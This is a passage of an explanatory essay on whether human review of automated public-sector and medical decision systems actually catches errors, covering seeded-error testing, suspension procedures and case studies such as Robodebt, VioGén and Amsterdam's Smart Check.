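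The log also missed some of what counsellors did. They entered most of the answers that the formula scored, so they could influence the result. For example, the list of 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work didn't include homelessness. Some counsellors ticked whatever seemed closest, while others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the formula produced. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also describes staff working around the system without openly correcting it. Human judgment therefore affected more than 0.58% of cases, though not always to the benefit of the unemployed person.

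In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified the data used for profiling. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019. The ministry had had the override figures since 2015 but had kept using the system.

### VioGén: 95% of scores accepted

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. An officer asks her a series of questions, and the software produces a score from no risk to extreme risk. The score affects how the police protect her. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, that protection can range from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button.

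The best-known figure about VioGén is that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases, which AlgorithmWatch traces to a 2014 study. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure and concludes that the decision is in effect left to an algorithm. Spanish officials were still giving the figure in 2024, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Either officers' behaviour barely changed in ten years or people have kept repeating the 2014 measurement.

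The 5% override rate alone doesn't show that review was nominal. If 5% of the scores were too low, officers could in principle have raised every one of them, but if 10% were too low, they could have caught at most half. The published figures don't establish how often the scores were wrong, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

About 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% of those with a low score reported being harmed again, according to The Star. These percentages aren't error rates, because a low score still allows for some risk and an officer can't know in advance which women will be harmed. The percentages also leave out violence that women didn't report. The Star also reports that since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had negligible or low scores.

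That is a terrible result, but its meaning depends on how many women receive such scores. If 85% of all women assessed received them (an invented figure) but made up only 56% of those killed, the system would be separating higher from lower risks, though far too weakly to justify giving these women little protection. If only half received them, the system would be no better than chance at identifying the women in most danger.

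Protection complicates the comparison further. When an officer raises a score, the woman gets more protection, which may prevent an attack. If it does, the records show a woman with a high score who came to no harm, and the officer's correct decision looks like an overreaction.

The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025 after questions about the system's effectiveness (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

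### Frequent disagreement without protection

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do as many sums as possible in five minutes and play a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted how well a person would do as an employee or a borrower. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" models used neither characteristic.

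In 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose one person from each of 12 pairs, and earned money based on how well one of the people they chose performed. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on their model could lead them to discriminate.

The two groups with AI followed its advice equally often. In an abstract on the same experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed 55% of the advice. Since each choice was between two people, tossing a coin would have matched the advice about half the time. An override rate of about 45% would look like vigorous oversight in a compliance report, but it didn't prevent discrimination by the generic models.

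The fair models reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because Germans and Italians tended to favour people of their own nationality. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

This was an online game with payments of a few euros, and professionals may behave differently when they hire a colleague. The fair and generic models also shared four inputs and probably often recommended the same person, which would make the two groups behave more alike. But the experiment shows why an organisation can't look for discrimination one case at a time. A recommendation to hire a man can be reasonable in each pair even when the pattern across a thousand pairs is discriminatory. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction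 on discrimination* (2025) therefore calls for monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. In the benefits office, an overall detection rate of 45% could hide that officers catch 60% of wrong refusals for men and 30% for women.

### Time per case

A very short review time can rule out a real check, as 1.2 seconds per claim did at Cigna. In Poland, the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some of the questions.

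A long review time proves much less than a short one, because a file can stay open while the officer is on the phone. Averages also hide how officers divide their time. Five officers who spend 1 minute on each of 360 claims and 36 minutes on each of the other 40 average 4.5 minutes per claim, the same as officers who spend 4.5 minutes on every claim. The uneven split could be neglect or sensible prioritising.

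*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer, at under 15 seconds each, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They had a better experience when they looked for the system's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline cases. The study was about how people experience oversight, so it can't show which approach catches more errors.

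An organisation can learn more by logging whether officers open the evidence than by measuring their average review time. An officer who approves 300 refusals without opening a single medical report hasn't checked them, however long each one took.

### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure the detection rate is to place known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among the real cases and count how many the officers correct. If officers catch 20 of 50, the estimate is 40%. With only 50 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%. That is enough to rule out the 80% an office might have assumed, but not to tell whether officers catch a third of errors or half.

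More seeds narrow the interval, but slowly. To halve the margin of error, an office needs four times as many:

| Seeds | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 22% to 61% |
| 50 | 20 | 28% to 54% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% |
| 200 | 80 | 33% to 47% |
| 400 | 160 | 35% to 45% |

About 100 seeded errors would be a reasonable minimum for an office that wants to know whether its officers catch most errors. Five officers would get 20 each, which is too few to rank them or discipline anyone. A sample of 100 would also contain too few errors of any rare kind to estimate reliably how often officers catch them. If officers miss all ten seeded errors of one kind, they might still catch a quarter of such errors in the long run.

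The seeded errors have to resemble the system's real errors. Suppose 80% of the real errors are missing facts, of which officers catch 20%, and the rest involve another person's medical report, of which they catch 90%. The true detection rate is 34%, but a test with equal numbers of each would give 55%. Errors found through appeals are convenient to use, but they may be easier to spot than the ones nobody has found, so the test may overstate the officers' detection rate.

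Airport security has used this method for decades. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, or shows an entirely fictional bag. The screener then sees a message saying whether they caught the fake threat. In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined whether airports could use these results to assess individual screeners. They recommended combining results until the sample was large enough, and using a large library of images representative of the items screeners have to find.

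Unlike an artificial bomb, a seeded refusal could do real harm by depriving a person of money, so the software has to stop every seed before it takes effect, even if the officer approves it. The office could use altered copies of old claims with new names and dates, as long as officers don't recognise them.

Seeding errors also makes officers more attentive. Adding 20 seeds a day to the benefits office's 400 recommendations would nearly double the share of errors, from 5% to 9.5%, and people find targets more easily when there are more of them. Adding 2 a day would raise the share only to 5.5%. Officers who know they are being tested may also try harder. The extra attention is welcome if seeding is permanent, because the office then measures the review claimants actually get. If the office seeds errors for only one month a year, it will probably overestimate how well officers do in the other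 eleven.

### Second opinions and later outcomes

In a blind second review, another reviewer reassesses a random sample as described earlier, but with the first reviewer's decision hidden as well as the AI output. This uses the system's real errors and also provides the estimate of p needed to interpret an override rate. But the second reviewer makes mistakes too. In the earlier example, only 16 of 92 disagreements with the system were real system errors, so someone has to settle each disagreement before counting it.

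Suppose second reviewers check 1,000 claims and, after settling disagreements, confirm 40 errors, and the first officers had corrected 4 of them. The estimated detection rate is 10%, with an interval of about 4% to 23%. The estimate is probably too high if both groups miss the same difficult errors. At 12 minutes a claim, the second review takes 200 hours, while reviewing 100 seeds at the usual 4.5 minutes takes 7.5 hours plus the time to prepare them.

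Later outcomes are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If 30 claimants win their appeals in a month, at least 30 errors got past review. The total is unknown because some people give up and nobody appeals against a payment they shouldn't have received. The share of appeals that succeed isn't the system's error rate, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Appeals also arrive months late, when the software may have changed. For rejected loan applicants, as explained earlier, there may be no later outcome to observe.

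### Checklists or experiments?

A regulator could check whether an organisation has the right arrangements for oversight, or test whether its reviewers catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a position paper, compares the two approaches. For the first, the regulator might use a checklist covering whether the overseer is adequately trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is inexpensive, but the benefits office could meet all three requirements while its officers catch only 10% of the errors.

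An organisation could test its oversight by having overseers monitor the system for a set period and measuring whether they detect errors and override them correctly. This needs people who know how to run such studies. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and it's unclear how often to repeat the test after software updates or staff changes. Small businesses would find the cost hardest to bear.

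The paper suggests starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test when the results aren't clear enough. But an office with nominal review can produce clear checklist results, so nothing would trigger the test. Testing randomly selected offices would avoid that.

Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to replace the claim that a human is in the loop with explicit tests of "reviewing power", meaning whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently. They propose tracking how long reviews take, what share of deliberately planted errors reviewers catch, and how often reviewers override or escalate a case. Their perspective paper presents no new data and doesn't say what share of planted errors reviewers should catch.

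Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, would require an agency to show that its proposed oversight works before it adopts the algorithm. This seems right for a system that decides benefit claims, since the office can run seeded cases through a trial version before any claimant depends on it. The office would still need to test again in use, because volunteers in a two-week trial may be more attentive than officers in their third year.

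### A test for the benefits office

The office could run the following test over 50 working days:

1. Two experienced officers each decide the same 400 randomly chosen claims without seeing the recommendations, then settle their disagreements. This takes them about 160 hours, plus discussion. If they find 20 wrong recommendations, the system's error rate is probably between 3% and 8%.
2. Someone outside the claims team prepares 100 seeded errors in roughly the same proportions as the real ones, spread across different groups of claimants.
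3. The software inserts 2 seeds a day, early and late in shifts, and prevents them from taking effect. Officers know that the office uses seeds but not when or where.
4. Officers work at their normal pace. A seed counts as caught only if the officer changes the outcome. Adding a doubtful comment to an approved refusal doesn't count.
5. Experienced officers reassess every real recommendation that reviewers changed during the test.

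Before the test begins, the office writes down what result it will accept. Otherwise, managers who see a result of 35% may convince themselves that they never expected more. *How to Test for Compliance* warns that, in hindsight, an organisation could justify any approach to oversight as the best possible one.

Say the office wants officers to catch more than half of the errors. With 100 seeds, it could set these thresholds:

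| Seeds caught | Result |
|---|---|
| 60 or more | Pass: the true rate is very probably above 50% |
| 41 to 59 | Unclear: repeat with more seeds |
| 40 or fewer | Fail: the true rate is very probably below 50% |

Officers who really catch 70% of errors would pass about 99% of the time, and those who catch 50% would pass about 3% of the time. The office should also require that more than half of the real changes were right, because otherwise officers could pass by rejecting almost everything.

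These thresholds are illustrative. There appears to be no accepted standard for the share of errors reviewers must catch. A hospital checking drug doses would need a far higher threshold than 50%, and the benefits office might too for claimants who would lose their only income.

If officers fail the test, the office can investigate why by giving them a new set of seeds with 12 minutes for each claim. If they now catch most of the errors, they lacked time in the first test. If they don't, the office can add links to the relevant documents, and if that helps, the recommendations had been too hard to check. Officers who still miss the errors with plenty of time and the right page in front of them probably can't recognise them. The office should also ask officers which seeds they had doubts about but approved anyway, because they may have had no authority to reject them or may have been afraid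 to.

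## What should happen when a stop condition is met?

Once the disability-benefits office knows why its officers miss wrong recommendations, it can choose a response that removes the cause.

| Response | What it can cure | What it can't cure |
|---|---|---|
| Don't launch | Prevents harm from all four conditions | Mistakes in the existing process |
| Suspend | Nothing by itself, but it limits harm while the office fixes the cause | The cause |
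| Narrow the use | Unverifiable outputs, unqualified reviewers or insufficient capacity, if the remaining cases avoid the problem | Missing accountability |
| Reduce the caseload | Insufficient capacity | The other three |
| Change the reviewers or their powers | Unqualified reviewers; insufficient capacity, with more staff; missing accountability, with real authority | Unverifiable outputs |
| Replace case review with another safeguard | Dependence on reviewers who can't check every case | Missing accountability |

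Full review would require cutting intake from 400 claims a day to 150 or increasing the number of officers from five to 14. Neither change would help if the office hasn't kept the medical reports, because the officers couldn't check the recommendations against them.

Narrowing the system's use can take less staff time. Suppose the system recommends granting 250 claims a day and refusing 150, with 10 mistakes in each group. The office could let the grants take effect without review and have officers decide the other 150 claims themselves, which would take all 30 hours they have. Officers who are right 80% of the time would grant 8 of the 10 claims that the system wrongly refused, but also 28 of the 140 that it rightly refused. Wrong refusals would fall from 10 to 2 a day, but total mistakes would rise from 20 to 40. The change is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal does more than 3.5 times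 as much harm as a wrong grant (28 / 8).

### Replacing case review

Manheim and Homewood's *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control from oversight, though people often call both oversight. Control prevents failures, through limits set in advance or a person who intervenes in time. For example, a car's fuel injection works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers build in limits beforehand. Oversight, in the paper's narrower sense, mostly detects failures and leads to corrections, as when a bank misses a fraudulent payment and reverses it later.

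The benefits office could both program the system never to recommend refusal when a medical report is missing and audit a random sample of decisions, paying claimants what it owes them. Correcting mistakes afterwards works only if somebody detects them and the office can undo enough of the harm in time. A claimant who has already lost their flat won't get it back when the office pays what it owes.

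Manheim and Homewood argue that for some deployments no available form of supervision is good enough. They say the developer or deployer must show that its safeguards are sufficient for the risk, and that saying a human is in the loop doesn't show this. They propose a written record of each safeguard, including the risks it covers, the assumptions it depends on, how it can fail and when someone will review it.

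The assumptions are the most useful part for deciding when to stop. For example, a self-driving car may be safe because a passenger can take over in heavy rain. If the company starts using it to take children to school, that safeguard is gone, even though the software hasn't changed. The paper is conceptual and tests none of this. It also accepts that some uses, such as a text-based game, may need no oversight, so weak review is a reason to stop only where mistakes matter.

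### How to stop and restart a system

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a playbook of suggested actions for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. *Manage*, the playbook's section on responding to risks, begins with whether an organisation should go ahead with an AI system at all. It notes that AI may not be the right solution, and recommends weighing the system's risks against its benefits and considering non-AI alternatives.

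For systems already in use, NIST says that bypassing or deactivating them may be necessary when:

- the system reaches the end of its life;
- the risks exceed what the organisation has decided to tolerate;
- adequate fixes are beyond the organisation's capacity;
- the feasible fixes don't meet legal or other standards;
- monitoring detects an impending risk that nobody can fix in time.

An office that needs 14 officers and can pay for only five meets the third description. But NIST sets no numbers and is revising the framework, so an office has to write its own procedure and settle five things before launch.

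**Who may stop it**

An officer or team leader will often notice a problem first and should be able to hold back a batch of decisions for a day. The official responsible for the system can then suspend it for longer. A different person should approve the restart, because the official may be under pressure to clear the backlog.

The office might suspend the system when officers fail a seeded test, when the required review time has exceeded the available time for two weeks, or when the accountable official leaves without a replacement. An update that breaks the links to the medical reports or a court ruling against the method would also be a trigger. Some laws described earlier also require suspension. When a trigger is a number, the suspension should take effect without a meeting, because a meeting gives managers a chance to explain the number away.

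**What replaces the system.** Without the system, five officers can decide 150 claims a day. After a 20-day suspension, 5,000 claims are waiting, and clearing them takes 1,000 hours, or about a month's work for eight extra officers. If the system's grant recommendations are still reliable, the office could reduce the backlog by letting those grants go through and having officers decide only the likely refusals. NIST recommends regularly reviewing plans for backup systems. The office also needs to check that its officers can still decide claims unaided, since they may have had little practice.

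The office has to assume that review of past decisions has been failing since the last date it has evidence that review worked. If officers passed a test 125 working days ago, the system has since recommended 18,750 refusals, of which about 1,250 were wrong. Even if officers caught 10% of those, about 1,125 people are still missing money. Rechecking every refusal would take 3,750 hours at 12 minutes each, so the office might start with people who lost their only income. NIST also recommends preserving evidence for later investigation, which means saving the old software version and its logs before anyone installs a fix.

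Before restarting the system, the office has to find the cause of the failure and then pass the test it failed, with new seeded errors. It could restart with 50 claims a day and add more as long as the results stay good. NIST suggests setting criteria for redeployment and retiring components that can't meet them. Setting a date to decide between repair and retirement would keep a suspension from dragging on while claims pile up.

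### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme lacked nearly all of this. It used fixed rules, not modern AI, to find people who might have been overpaid welfare. The rules compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. When the figures didn't match and the person hadn't provided other evidence, the scheme often spread the annual income evenly across the year.

That method fails for anyone with irregular work. Say someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits. Averaging spreads those earnings across the whole year, giving an income of A$1,000 in each of its 26 fortnights. The person correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but appears to have hidden A$13,000. Australian law based the payments on what people actually earned each fortnight.

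The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had evidence of the problem before launch. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had also advised that debts based on averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and said that the method for calculating overpayments wouldn't change.

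From July 2016, the scheme ran mainly online. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts in this phase. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, had already raised concerns with her superiors, and in January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. By then the scheme was under heavy public criticism. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at that point.

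Instead, the government required staff to take a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. This removed some of the automation but kept the method that produced the wrong amounts, and staff who had to apply that method couldn't protect people from its errors.

The department also paused averaging for some unfinished reviews in February 2017, then resumed it in August without having established that it was lawful. In March, a tribunal had ruled in one person's case that averaging was unlawful. The department didn't appeal, but it didn't apply the ruling to anyone else.

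According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that a focus on promised savings meant "it was never an option to stop". It also found that the head of one department halted work on a request for legal advice, concerned that the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, might learn that it was unlawful. Officials at the Department of Social Services misled the Ombudsman about the scheme's legality. Both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme, so an outside investigation meant to protect people helped keep it going.

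By July 2017, the minister responsible for the Robodebt scheme knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor, but he didn't order a comprehensive review. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging in November 2019, almost three years after the criticism had become intense, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

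The scheme wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and the government agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion in 2020. In September 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The scheme never achieved its promised savings, partly because the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

Many people could have raised the alarm, and several did, but most of those with the power to stop the scheme had promised its savings or would have had to explain why they had approved it. One exception was a minister who took over the social services portfolio after the scheme's launch. The New Daily reports that the Royal Commission found the scheme would probably have ended if he had promptly asked for legal advice in early 2017.

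The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems and a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials. It also recommended that the agency not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it, and that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body might have found the unlawful method sooner, but the recommendation doesn't include the power to switch a system off.

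The benefits office should recheck its 18,750 refusals itself. If it instead writes to the people it refused and waits for them to ask for a new decision, it may miss most of those it harmed. In Robodebt's pilot, about 60% of people didn't respond when the department tried to contact them.

### Smart Check

Amsterdam stopped much sooner. Its machine-learning model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and flagged those that caseworkers should investigate for possible mistakes or fraud. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of it in 2025.

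The city had tried to build a fair model. It left out gender, nationality and age, and used a type of model whose scores people could inspect. It also consulted a council that represented welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project. Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, and the difference largely disappeared.

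In 2023, Amsterdam tried the model on real applications for about three months. It was biased again, but in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. By the city's assessment, it also did no better than the existing method at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the project that year.

The city stopped because the model had failed, not because it had found that caseworkers' review was nominal. Stopping also returned applicants to the old process, in which caseworkers may have biases of their own. But the pilot was a time-limited test, and the city was willing to accept a negative result. The city could also keep using its existing method, whereas the Australian government had already counted on Robodebt's savings in its budget.

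### Justifying both the system and the oversight

Green argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse, and the manual step in Robodebt fits this argument. A policy that promises protection reviewers can't provide still gives an agency a reason to adopt a faulty system. The agency can praise its algorithm as more objective than people and, when critics object, say that people make the final decision. Green's example is Austria's employment service, which promoted the precision of its system for assessing jobseekers but also described the result as just a second opinion.

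When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the reviewer. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, even though he had said himself that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green puts more of the responsibility on the people who chose to use the system.

Even perfect review wouldn't answer every objection. Correcting every false match wouldn't make it right to put a whole neighbourhood under surveillance. Good review could also make such a system harder to oppose, because critics could no longer point to its mistakes.

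Besides the proof that oversight works, described earlier, Green wants an agency to justify using the system at all. It would first rule out uses that violate basic rights, then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for judgment | Much need for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm can decide mostly or entirely alone | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
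| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

The benefits office might automate adding up a claimant's income, which needs little judgment, and leave officers to decide whether someone with a fluctuating illness can work, which needs a lot. This is a more precise choice than automating both and having a reviewer check the results.

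If people and an algorithm are to work together, Green wants quick, cheap experiments with members of the public first, then experiments with the professionals who will use the system. The agency would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need city council approval to use surveillance technology.

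This is a better basis for launching a system than a promise of human review. But public approval adds less protection if the agency hides the evidence, as happened when Australian ministers approved Robodebt based on a misleading description. The tests would also take agencies time and money, and would delay useful systems. Green's claim that people can't perform the oversight that policies expect is too broad to settle the question for a particular office.

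### Can stopping do more harm than continuing?

A system with weak review may still harm fewer people than unaided staff would. In the benefits office, for example, switching the system off would raise wrong decisions from 20 to 80 a day. Two medical systems show what an organisation needs to make this argument.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or, as usual, by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk.

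The latest results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. There were 82 among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the group without AI, a 12% lower rate with AI. The plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI support reduced interval cancers, but it makes a large increase unlikely. Screening with AI also found 338 cancers, against 262 without it, and needed 44% fewer readings.

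Some radiologists in the MASAI trial probably accepted wrong suggestions from the AI, as those in the Dratsch experiment did. The researchers didn't need to know how often, because missed cancers would tend to show up later as interval cancers. If a similar programme dropped the AI over worries about automation bias, then for every 100,000 women screened, it would find about 140 fewer cancers and radiologists would have to do about 92,000 more readings.

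The trial doesn't support removing radiologists, since at least one still read every mammogram. It tested one AI system in one country, and some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women who had them.

Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease goes further. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, analyses photographs of the retina without needing a clinician to interpret them. It refers the patient to an eye specialist, recommends another screening in 12 months or reports that the photographs aren't good enough. US regulators authorised it in 2018 after a trial compared its results with those of an independent reading centre that used more detailed images. The system detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of the others.

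Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as intended, and carries malpractice insurance. A family doctor therefore doesn't have to take the blame for a diagnosis they can't check. But patients can still lose their sight if the system misses their disease, as it does for about one in eight patients who have it.

Without an autonomous AI eye test, patients often go unexamined. In a US trial with 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the test at their regular clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. Of those with an abnormal result from the autonomous test, 64% went on to see a specialist.

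Suppose 100 patients have the disease and these rates apply. The autonomous test flags 87 of them, and about 56 reach a specialist. If every patient were referred directly instead, only 22 of the 100 would be examined, so stopping the system would leave about 34 more people without care. But where more than 56% of patients already attend an accurate examination, replacing it with the autonomous test would do harm.

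These systems have supporting evidence that nominal review does not. Researchers compared MASAI's whole workflow with the usual one, and tested the eye-screening system against a better examination. Nobody justifies the eye-screening system by citing a reviewer who has no time to check its results. Both systems have a limited task and a clear next step for patients with suspicious results.

The benefits office can make a similar comparison. The table assumes that officers who review recommendations don't spoil any correct ones:

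| Option | Wrong decisions a day | Additional claims waiting each day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the system; officers catch 10% of errors | 18 | 0 |
| Switch it off; five officers decide alone | 30 | 250 |
| Switch it off; 14 officers decide alone | 80 | 0 |
| Add linked documents; officers catch 80% of errors | 4 | About 9 |

Adding the links is clearly best. If that takes 20 working days, keeping the system running would lead to 360 wrong decisions over that period, while 14 officers working without it would make 1,600. On these figures, the office should keep the system running while it adds the links, unless the law requires suspension. It should also tell claimants that review currently catches few mistakes, and make appeals easy.

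This conclusion depends on the 5% error rate. If officers catch only 10% of the errors, the system does as badly as 14 unaided officers once about 22% of its recommendations are wrong. An office can rule that out if its audit puts the rate between 3% and 8%. Without an audit, it has no grounds for saying that stopping would do more harm. A low average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. If the system is wrong about 40% of claimants with handwritten medical reports, the office should stop using it for them straight away and let officers decide those claims.
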